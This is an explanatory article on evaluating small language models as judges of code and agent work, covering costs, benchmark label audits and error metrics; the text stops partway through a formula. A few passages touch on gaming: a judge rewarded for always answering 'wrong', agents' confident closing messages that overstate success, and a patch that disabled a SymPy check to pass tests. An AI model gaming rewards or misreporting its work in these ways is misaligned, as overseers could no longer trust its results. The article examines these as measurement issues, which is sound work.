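# Small language models as judges of code and agent work: how reliable they are and how to measure it

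## What a small model does when it reviews code or an agent's work

A language model can judge software by comparing a piece of code with a description of what the code should do and deciding whether the two match. It can also judge the work of a software agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps. A small language model is one that fits on a single consumer or workstation machine. Researchers have begun to test small models as judges because they are cheap to run and don't require sending code to an outside service.

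One review shows what the job involves. QuixBugs, a public collection of short programs with known defects, contains a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, so that `gcd(35, 21)` gives 7:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku, a low-cost model from Anthropic, reviewed a faulty `gcd` function. Haiku rejected the code and explained that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then calls itself with the same arguments, so the function never reaches an answer. It proposed moving the remainder to the second position, `gcd(b, a % b)`, and the edited function returned 7 and passed the QuixBugs tests. A developer who receives this review has a failing input, the faulty line and a repair, and can check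 all three in a minute. Claude Haiku runs in the cloud, so the example illustrates the task but doesn't show how well a small model does it.

### The forms of the job

The simplest judge gives a yes/no verdict on one program. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) shows the model a description of a function, its signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a candidate implementation, and asks for only a 0 or a 1. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) compares three versions of the request: a bare verdict, a verdict with a brief explanation, and a verdict followed by a justification and corrected code whenever the answer is no. The gcd review uses the third version. Asking for an explanation or corrected code can change the verdict.

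Whether the judge sees a correct answer also matters. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests small judges mostly on mathematics, science and general reasoning, and gives them the correct answer along with the one they have to judge. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) withholds any reference solution because a reviewer of new code doesn't have one. A judge that is given the correct answer mainly has to compare the two, so its accuracy figures probably overstate how well it will review code without a reference solution.

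A judge can also choose among several programs. In the 2026 study by Crupi and colleagues, one small model writes up to ten candidate functions for a task and a second one judges each of them. The judge answers with a single token (the unit of text a model reads and writes), here 0 or 1, and the probability it gives that token is used as its confidence, p. A candidate scores p if the judge calls it correct and 1 − p if the judge calls it wrong. For example, if the verdicts on three candidates are "correct" at 0.9, "correct" at 0.6 and "wrong" at 0.7, the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the system returns the first candidate. As long as at least one candidate is correct, the judge only has to rank a correct one first, and mistakes lower down do no harm. This is easier than giving a verdict that will be used on its own.

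Scores on a scale suit qualities that come in degrees. Crupi and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate written summaries of code from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and readability, and compared the ratings with those of nine human judges. A model that is good at one form of judging isn't necessarily good at another. The best yes/no judge that Laddha and colleagues tested came only ninth at scoring conversations.

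The last two forms are closer to daily work and harder to grade. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, and its reviewer comments on particular lines. The change may have several defects or none, and a comment can be true but not worth a developer's time. Farrag cites an open-source study in which developers rejected most of the review comments that agents wrote. A judge of an agent's work often reviews the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and their results. For a bug fix, that might include the original complaint, the files the agent opened, its edits, the output of each command and a closing message in which the agent claims success. The judge has to decide whether the agent finished the task, and the closing message is weak evidence that it did.

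### Why ask a model when tests exist

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Good tests are better evidence than any model's opinion, so the case for using a judge depends on how often such tests are missing. Nearly every study of code judges uses test results as the correct answers when scoring the judge.

Jin and Chen point out that many real reviews come without comprehensive tests or a formal specification, so the reviewer has only the code and a requirement written in ordinary language.

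Even when tests exist, they can be very weak. The 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues checked the 230 Java problems in CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects. For 20 of them, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. An empty function passed the tests for another 9, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed for 17 more. Trivial functions could therefore pass about one in eight of the 210 problems whose reference solutions worked. Farrag found that in the code Jin and Chen released for a set of basic Python problems, the test files defined their checks but never called them, so a wrong program could pass.

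Running tests on a real project also means rebuilding the environment it expects, with the right libraries, versions and services. Farrag notes that avoiding this work was one of the original motives for code judges. A model could write the missing tests instead, but someone still has to run them, and model-written tests sometimes reject correct programs.

### Why a small model on a local machine

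Laddha and colleagues calculate the cost of using a commercial judge as N · (αB_in + βB), where N is the number of items, B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. They argue that this cost becomes a bottleneck above roughly ten thousand judgments. When the judge reviews trajectories, the records of an agent's work, input is likely to make up most of the cost, because a trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens while the verdict is one word.

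They name three further objections to commercial judges. The inputs leave the local network, which some owners of private code can't accept. The provider can change the model without notice. Remote calls also add delay. The second objection deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the error rate has to be measured again whenever the provider changes the model. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. A company can also retrain it on in-house programming languages that no public model has seen.

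Speed depends on the machine and on how much the judge writes. Crupi and colleagues timed pairs of small models, one writing functions and the other judging them, on a single graphics card that cost about $1,000. Writing and judging ten candidate functions took between 10 and 26 seconds, or about 1 to 2.6 seconds each. A judge that reasons at length before answering would be slower.

For several model sizes, the same study gives the July 2025 Amazon price of the cheapest card that can run an uncompressed model of that size. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

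| Parameters | Graphics card | Memory | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion | RTX 3060 | 12 GB | $300 |
| 8 billion | RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,000 |
| 15 billion | L40S | 48 GB | $7,500 |
| 27 to 33 billion | A100 | 80 GB | $17,000 |
| 70 billion | three A100s | 240 GB | $50,000 |

Card prices in the table rise steeply beyond the consumer cards. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has about seven times as many parameters as the 4-billion version, but its card costs more than fifty times as much.

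### What counts as small

Researchers define "small" differently. Crupi and colleagues use the word only for models under 5 billion parameters, because these run on consumer graphics cards. Laddha and colleagues include models of up to 14 billion. The 2025 study on code and summaries used "smaller", in quotation marks, for models with tens of billions. A claim that small models can or can't judge code therefore means little unless the reader knows which sizes its author tested.

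Compression has raised the practical limit well beyond 14 billion parameters. An uncompressed model normally stores each parameter in 16 bits, so 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB before any working memory. Rounding each parameter to about 4 bits cuts that to about a quarter. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 56 GB uncompressed and 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits. In *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, Popular AI (2026) runs the compressed model on the 24 GB RTX 3090, the $1,000 card in the table, and calls 32 GB comfortable. Rounding changes the model slightly, so it is safer to measure errors on the compressed version that will do the reviewing.

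Memory and speed both limit which models can run locally. A mixture-of-experts model is faster than an ordinary model of the same size because it divides much of its network into parts, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. All the parameters must still be in memory, but the computation per token is that of a much smaller model. A name such as 35B-A3B means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total, of which 3 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of such a model need about 17.5 GB plus overhead, which is why models of 30 to 35 billion parameters now count as local.

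Several models of this size with freely downloadable weights were available in late 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model was released on 4 December for local deployment and coding. Its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, would hold a very long trajectory. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) also presents the new family as one for users' own devices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active, that occupies about 20 GB and ran offline on a laptop. It passes each token through its middle layers three times, so the computation per token is closer to that of a 5.4-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab compares it with Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Muse Glimmer and two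 versions of Google's Gemma 4, one with 31 billion parameters and one with 26 billion, about 4 billion of them active.

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmicro, a family of still smaller models, on 1 December, according to Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026). These are base models, trained to continue text, and they would need further training to follow a reviewer's instructions.

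Research on small judges lags behind these releases. The two 2026 studies that define "small" tested Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, all of which were at least a generation old by December 2026.

### Training to solve and training to judge

Two kinds of further training can make a general model a better judge. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on inputs paired with the right answers. Each training step makes the model more likely to produce the given answer. For a code judge, the input is a requirement and a program, and the answer labels the program correct or wrong.

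In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts at a task, with no answer to copy. An automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In coding, the check is usually a test run.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common way of carrying this out. For one prompt the model produces a group of G answers, and the check gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The "advantage" of answer i is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

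```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If one of four attempts at a programming task passes the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so training needs tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

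Both methods can train a model to solve problems or to judge solutions. The two uses are easy to confuse because both involve a problem, a program and a test result. A solver reads the problem and is rewarded for writing a program that passes the tests. A judge is given the program as well, and is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the tests. A judge can earn its reward by guessing far more easily than a solver, since hardly any solver could guess its way through a decent test suite. About 70% of the programs in the data of Crupi and colleagues were wrong, so a judge that always answered "wrong" would be rewarded about 70% of the time without reading any code.

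Some evidence suggests that a model's ability to write code can differ from its ability to judge it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), models misjudged many programs that they had written. Among 15 models in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct engineering functions in 54.1% of attempts, against 87.1% for the leader, yet ranked third at writing tests that separate correct code from incorrect. Neither result shows whether training a model to solve problems also improves its judgment, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Until someone makes that comparison for a given model, the coding scores in its release notes are a poor guide to how well it reviews code. For example, Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini resolves 48.2% of the tasks in the coding benchmark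 DeepSWE v1.1, but this score doesn't measure how often the model would reject someone else's correct code.

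## Building a test set with labels that can be trusted

A test set for a judge is a collection of programs, patches or agent runs, each labelled correct or faulty. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels gives two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the judge calls wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that it calls correct. Wrong labels distort both rates. For example, if a program labelled correct has a bug and the judge rejects it for that bug, the verdict is counted as a false rejection.

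The basic procedure is to collect items, check the tests, label the items by running the tests, remove duplicates, split the items so that no task is in both the training and the test data, and record how many items are correct and how many are faulty. Checking the tests before running them on thousands of programs saves work.

### How 774 tasks became 722

Crupi and colleagues followed this procedure in their 2026 study of small judges. They started with 774 Java programming tasks, each with a description and a set of tests. Of these, 230 came from CoderEval and 544 from MultiPL-E, which translates two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), into other languages. Before using any task, the researchers ran the previous section's checks on reference solutions and trivial functions, and looked for tests whose results changed from run to run.

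| | CoderEval | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the start | 230 | 544 |
| Reference solution fails its own tests | −20 | no reference solution |
| Empty function passes | −9 | 0 |
| Function returning a fixed value passes | −17 | 0 |
| Same program passes on one run and fails on another | −3 | −3 |
| Tasks left | 181 | 541 |

The checks removed more than a fifth of CoderEval's tasks. MultiPL-E looks much cleaner, but partly because it comes without reference solutions, so the checks couldn't show that a correct program would pass its tests. The checks also catch only very weak tests. For example, they would keep a suite with three easy inputs because it fails an empty function, even though it would also pass a program that breaks on a fourth input.

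Each of five small models then wrote ten programs for every task, 36,100 in all. Crupi and colleagues removed incomplete functions, functions with empty bodies, duplicates within a task, and programs with non-ASCII characters. That left 27,998 programs, which they labelled by running the tests.

They split the data by task, with 504 tasks for training, 73 for validation and 145 for testing. Splitting by program would have been a mistake because, with up to fifty programs per task, a judge could have seen forty attempts at a function in training and recognised the right approach in the other ten. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) apply the same rule to agents' work. They set aside 20% of the software issues and put every recorded attempt at those issues in the test set.

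Accuracy means little unless you know what a judge would score by giving every item the same verdict. That score depends on the balance of correct and faulty items. On the Crupi data, always answering "wrong" would score about 70%. Hu and Chong's test set has 28,741 successful runs and 14,704 failed ones, so always answering "success" would score 66%. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point to an extreme case, a public set of faulty programs from an online programming judge. It has no correct programs, so a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score.

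The difficulty of the faulty items also matters, because a program that fails every test is easier to reject than one that fails a single unusual case. Deng and colleagues built a set of 900 programs from programming contests and spread the faulty ones over five bands of official scores, from near-total failures to near misses. They also reran every program on the official tests and kept only those that got their original score.

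### An audit of a published benchmark

Jin and Chen released a benchmark with their study of code reviewers. Each item pairs a "canonical" program that should be correct with a buggy version, and includes a written requirement and some tests. There are 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. Farrag audited the labels in November 2026 before using the programs to test six newer models.

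The MBPP tests defined their checks but never called them, so any program that loaded passed, including all 533 canonical programs and 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the checks, 507 canonical programs passed and no buggy ones did. Running the tests on an empty function would have exposed the problem. The HumanEval and QuixBugs tests did run, but 12 of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs and 35 of the 40 buggy QuixBugs programs passed them.

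The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 requirements. Pairs with the same requirement shared a canonical program, so each canonical program appeared about six times on average, and an error in its label was counted each time. Eight canonical programs that failed stronger tests accounted for 46 pairs. Repetition also makes results look more precise than they are, because repeated verdicts on one program add much less information than verdicts on different programs. Farrag kept each program once and calculated uncertainty over groups of related tasks.

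The buggy programs had a different problem, broken indentation, which Jin and Chen's prompts told reviewers to ignore. Of 528 distinct buggy MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly for this reason. Forty programs differed from the canonical program only in indentation, and 28 of those had no known defect once it was restored. If a reviewer followed its instructions and accepted those 28, each would have counted as a false acceptance.

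Farrag then ran the programs on the strongest public tests, including HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many inputs to the original tests. Farrag left out programs that did not compile, that the tests could not assess, or whose labels disagreed with the test results. The audited set, which also included Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, had 424 correct and 612 faulty programs.

Even these labels contained many errors. After the six models had reviewed the programs, Farrag found valid inputs that caused 79 of the 424 programs labelled correct, nearly one in five, to fail. Inputs that a model had generated for another part of the study exposed 36 of them. Farrag found another 39 by searching through every program that at least one reviewer had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. In 29 of those 39, a reviewer had already identified the defect. Many were Java programs that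 mishandled very large or negative numbers.

One MBPP task shows how an audit can miss such a defect. The program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The requirement's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The canonical program makes the same kind of mistake for an input of 7, and it still passed the audit because the example was wrong.

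### What the corrected labels changed

On the audited labels, the six reviewers rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct when asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then adjudicated the disputed labels by comparing each program with its written requirement as well as its tests. On the adjudicated labels, the false rejection rate for the same verdicts fell to 5.9%. Of the 406 apparent false rejections that came with a fix, 285 were of programs that turned out to be defective.

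The size of the drop depends partly on what counts as a defect. Twenty-nine programs failed only at numeric limits, for instance on integers too large for their type. If these programs count as correct, the rate is 8.7%. A team whose code never handles such numbers might reasonably prefer that figure.

The correction may also be biased, because Farrag mostly searched for defects in programs that reviewers had rejected. As an invented example, suppose a judge rejects 60 of 400 programs labelled correct, and someone rechecks those 60 and finds that 40 are faulty. Removing the 40 cuts the false rejection rate from 15% to 5.6% (20 of 360). If 34 of the 340 accepted programs are also faulty but nobody has checked them, the true rate is 6.1% (20 of 326), so the corrected figure is only slightly too low.

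The false acceptance rate is distorted much more. Suppose the set also has 600 programs known to be faulty, and the judge accepted 6 of them, a rate of 1%. Adding the 40 faulty programs it rejected and the 34 it accepted brings the true rate to 40 of 674, or 5.9%. For this reason, Farrag's 5.9% for false rejection is probably closer to the truth than 16.0%, but the false acceptance rate of about 1% in the same study is less certain. Farrag uses the audited labels for the main results and the adjudicated ones as a check.

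The remedy is to recheck accepted items as carefully as rejected ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* for 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. They agreed on seven written rules before recalculating any scores. Language models applied the rules, each author checked 30 patches, and the first author made the final decisions. Eight labels changed from faulty to correct, mostly because the failing test checked a detail that the issue had not asked for, and three changed from correct to faulty. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 had falsely rejected 5 of 30 correct patches under the old labels and 2 of 35 under the new ones. Shen and colleagues had already seen the reviewer's verdicts when they rechecked the labels, so the new labels may still be biased in its favour.

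### Agent patches and hidden tests

Many labels for agents' patches come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue's text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. A patch counts as correct if it passes all of the task's tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix; the others should pass both before and after. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for unfair tests.

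Some passing patches are wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write tests to reveal differences in behavior between the patches and the developers' fixes, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. One patch was meant to stop the mathematics library SymPy from rejecting valid points as imaginary. It switched off the check in the mode where the error occurred, so SymPy would also accept points that really were imaginary.

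But a difference in behaviour does not prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which audits 33 studies in this area, reports that 22 of the 77 were incorrect, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. Extrapolating from this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all the passing patches are wrong.

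Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a model write tests for code that the fix affects but the old tests never reach. The model then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). In a hand-checked sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

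Not all of these rejections are clear-cut. In one Django task, the issue asked for a database password to be passed to another program in a new way. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and failed a new test that used a password stored as a number. That could be a real bug, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. In Shen and colleagues' data, which use these stronger tests, a model judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 faulty patches. It found no such requirement for 32 and marked 14 as uncertain; the other three had failed no test. No person checked those judgments, but they suggest that 20% overestimates the share of patches that fail to do what the issue asked.

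The studies cover different agents, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if even 10% of the patches labelled correct are faulty, a perfect judge will appear to have a 10% false rejection rate.

Tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own fix, and they revised or removed those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many good patches the tests would reject.

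The original tests have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 didn't solve reliably. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another task came from a change that fixed three issues, and its tests check all three although the description covers only one. When a judge accepts a working patch that such tests reject, its correct verdict is counted as a false acceptance.

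Newer benchmarks are not necessarily better. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and marked 249 as broken, while a review led by AI agents marked 200. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so it seems risky to rely on a model alone to find weak tests.

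The program that reads the test results can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues report that repairs to SWE-bench's log reader alone changed the recorded result of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. Shen and colleagues had a similar bug in their script, which missed failures that Django lists only at the end of its log and so wrongly replaced three patches that the stronger tests had rejected. When they later gave these patches to their reviewer models, every model accepted all three at every effort setting. Under the corrected labels, one of the three is correct and the other two are faulty.

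Even when the labels on public tasks are right, a judge may also remember the official fix. Shen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write the fixes from the issue text alone. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the issue, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced all of them. Opus accepted 71% of faulty patches in reviews where memory of the fix seemed decisive, and 46% in other reviews, though harder patches could explain the difference. Shen and colleagues did not test whether their smaller models remembered the fixes. Using private or very recent code avoids most of the problem.

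### Agent runs, pull requests and work without tests

Hu and Chong label whole trajectories by testing the final patch. Their trajectories come from a set of 258,000, all produced by one agent system running one model. The labels cover only the result, so a run whose patch passes counts as a success even if the agent ignored an instruction or damaged something outside the tested code. Hu and Chong also excluded the 16% of trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or ended without a patch. The runs without a patch would have been easy to reject, but the long ones may have been among the hardest to judge. Error rates measured on the remaining runs may not hold for an agent's everyday work.

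Labels for pull requests can come from the project's later history. If developers later fix a fault that a pull request introduced, that request has a confirmed defect, often at known lines. These are real bugs that someone thought worth fixing, which is an advantage over planted ones. But a pull request without a later fix may still have faults that rarely show up or that nobody has noticed yet, and faults in recent changes have had less time to surface. A reviewer that points out one of these faults will seem to have raised a false alarm, as Farrag's reviewers did when they named defects that the labels had missed.

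Agents that do other work, such as answering customers or filling in forms, often produce nothing that a test can run, so people have to read the record and decide whether the agent succeeded. They can miss what the record leaves out, and an agent's confident closing message may mislead them. They also disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. Agreement may well be lower for tasks that are harder to define than a bug fix. Keeping every annotator's answer, not just the majority's, lets researchers see whether a model judge errs on clear cases or on ones that people also dispute.

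Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases in a separate category. They also recommend recording where the tests and their expected results came from, what behaviour the tests cover, how they were run and who settled disputes. With that record, someone who doubts a label later can recheck it without repeating the whole audit.

### Checklist

- Run the reference solution, an empty function and a function with a fixed return value through every test suite. These checks removed 46 CoderEval tasks and would have exposed the uncalled MBPP tests.
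- Repeat the test runs and drop tasks with unstable results, as Crupi and colleagues did with six.
- Compare some recorded results with the full test logs. A faulty log reader cost Shen and colleagues three patches, two of them faulty ones that no reviewer caught.
- Compile every program labelled faulty. Among the buggy MBPP programs in Jin and Chen's benchmark, 277 did not compile, and 28 of those had no known defect apart from their indentation.
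- Count distinct tasks and programs, since 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 requirements.
- Keep all attempts at a task on the same side of the split, or the judge can learn the answers to the test tasks in training.
- Record the numbers of correct and faulty items and the score of a constant judge. On a set with only faulty programs, rejecting everything scores 100%.
- Compare the tests with the written requirement. The `get_annotation` tests reject working patches, and an MBPP example gives a wrong factorial.
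- Add stronger tests where they exist, then check that other correct solutions still pass. For 53 tasks, the first version of the SWE-ABS tests was tied to the developers' own fix.
- Recheck labels on accepted and rejected items alike, under rules written in advance. Farrag found 79 defective programs mainly by looking at rejected ones, so the accepted ones may hide more.
- Keep an "uncertain" label. Wang and colleagues could not settle 51 of the 77 patches they examined.

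## Measuring the reviewer's errors

A judge's two error rates come from four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. Take a 3-billion-parameter model that Crupi and colleagues tested before giving it any training as a judge. It rejected 22% of the correct programs and accepted 36% of the faulty ones, and about 70% of the programs were faulty. For every 100 programs, that works out as:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
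|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | a = 23.4 | b = 6.6 | 30 |
| Faulty programs | c = 25.2 | d = 44.8 | 70 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

```
false rejection (FR)      = b / (a + b)                = 22%
false acceptance (FA)     = c / (c + d)                = 36%
recall, correct items     = a / (a + b) = 1 − FR       = 78%
recall, faulty items      = d / (c + d) = 1 − FA       = 64%
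precision of acceptances  = a / (a + c)                = 48%
precision of rejections   = d / (b + d)                = 87%
accuracy                  = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)  = 68.2%
balanced accuracy         = average of the two recalls = 71%
Cohen's kappa             = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

Recall is the share of a class that the judge labels correctly. Precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind, such as rejections, that are correct. A developer whose code is rejected can use precision to estimate how likely the code is to be faulty.

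"False positive" has two opposite meanings, so published figures need careful reading. Crupi and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so their false positives are faulty programs that the judge accepted. In bug detection, the term usually means a correct program that the judge flagged as faulty.

The model's accuracy is 68.2%, but a constant judge that always answers "wrong" would score 70% on the same programs. The constant judge also has a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. For the faulty class, F1 is 2d / (2d + b + c), which gives 0.74 for the model and 0.82 for the constant judge. Neither measure shows that the model can partly distinguish correct programs from faulty ones, even though it accepts correct programs about twice as often.

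Balanced accuracy and kappa both show whether a judge does better than one that always gives the same verdict. Such a constant judge gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected if the judge gave the same numbers of acceptances and rejections at random. The model accepts 48.6% of programs and rejects 51.4%, while 30% are actually correct, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.486 + 0.70 × 0.514, or about 0.506. With an accuracy of 0.682, the model's kappa is (0.682 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.36, compared with 0 for any constant judge. Crupi and colleagues report 0.35, and the difference probably comes from rounding.

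### The same judge at another base rate

Most of the programs in that study were faulty because small models wrote them. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, reviewed code of which only 10% was faulty, it would flag 6.4 faulty programs and 19.8 correct ones out of every 100, so only about a quarter of the programs it flagged would be faulty.

| | 70% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|
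| Accuracy | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy of the best constant judge | 70% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Precision of rejections | 87% | 24% |
| Precision of acceptances | 48% | 95% |

The judge is the same, and accuracy rose while kappa and the precision of rejections fell only because the mix of items changed. At a base rate of 5%, kappa would drop to 0.15, and the judge's agreement would fall from "fair" to "weak" on the scale that Crupi and colleagues use.

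Odds give a quick way to work out the precision of rejections for any base rate. A rejection multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by (1 − FA) / FR, here 0.64 / 0.22, or about 2.9. Odds of 70 to 30 become about 6.8 to 1, and odds of 10 to 90 become about 1 to 3. For half of this judge's rejections to be correct, roughly 26% of the items must be faulty. The base rate also affects the precision of much better reviewers. Even with the adjudicated false rejection rate of 5.9%, Farrag calculates that 35% of the six reviewers' rejections would be of correct code at a base rate of 10%, against 12% at 30%.

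Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that these shifts make accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa poor guides for choosing a judge. They recommend balanced accuracy or, equivalently, Youden's J, which is 1 − FR − FA. J is 0 for a judge that always gives the same verdict, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0.42 in the example.

In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 chatbot responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

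That argument is about judges that compare models, where both kinds of error distort the result. It applies less well to code review. Judge A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, and a development team might reasonably prefer B. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, even when one kind of error does more harm. For a reviewer, it seems better to report both rates and then calculate the expected flags per 100 items at the team's own base rate.

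### How precise the error rates are

An error rate from a small test set can be far off. The Wilson interval is a good default for a rate p measured on n items:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With z = 1.96 this gives a 95% interval, meaning that intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. If a judge rejects 11 of 50 correct programs, its false rejection rate is 22%, with an interval from 13% to 35%. If it rejects 110 of 500, the interval narrows to between 19% and 26%. The Wilson interval is also useful when there are no errors, where the simplest textbook formula gives a zero-width interval. A coding agent in Farrag's study accepted none of 157 buggy programs, so the Wilson interval for its false acceptance rate is from 0% to 2.4%.

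The formula assumes that the items are independent, but programs written for the same task aren't. A judge that gets a task's requirement wrong will probably misjudge many of that task's programs. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of items divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per task and ρ is the correlation between verdict errors within a task. The test set of Crupi and colleagues has 5,641 programs for 145 tasks, or about 39 per task. If ρ were 0.2, an illustrative value, those programs would provide about as much information as 660 independent ones.

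A more direct method is to bootstrap by drawing whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculating the rate, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The hard part is deciding which problems to group as one task. Farrag grouped each HumanEval problem with its Java translation, which left 281 independent groups of correct programs out of 424 programs.

When two judges review the same items, the comparison should pair their verdicts on each item. For example, judge A might reject 44 of 200 correct programs and judge B might reject 32. Treated as separate samples, the difference of 6 points has an interval of about ±8 points and could easily be due to chance. But if 28 of the rejected programs were the same, A alone rejected 16 and B alone rejected 4, and only those 20 disagreements contribute to the difference. The paired interval is about ±4 points around the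 same difference, which excludes zero. McNemar's test also uses only the disagreements. Two equally strict judges would split 20 disagreements at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 about 1.2% of the time.

A real difference can be too small to matter, so researchers should set the smallest difference worth acting on before they see the results. Farrag decided beforehand that a change of five percentage points in the false rejection rate would justify switching between two review prompts. The measured difference was 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 6.7, so the prompts differed, but the true difference could have been above or below five points. With the adjudicated labels, the difference was 2.2 points, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.0. That whole interval is below five, so the prompts were equivalent under the rule set beforehand. However, Farrag ran this second analysis after seeing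 the main results.

### From accept rate to pass rate

Teams often use a judge to estimate how many of an agent's runs succeed. The share that the judge accepts is a biased estimate, because it leaves out some successes and includes some failures:

```
accept rate    = pass rate × (1 − FR) + (1 − pass rate) × FA
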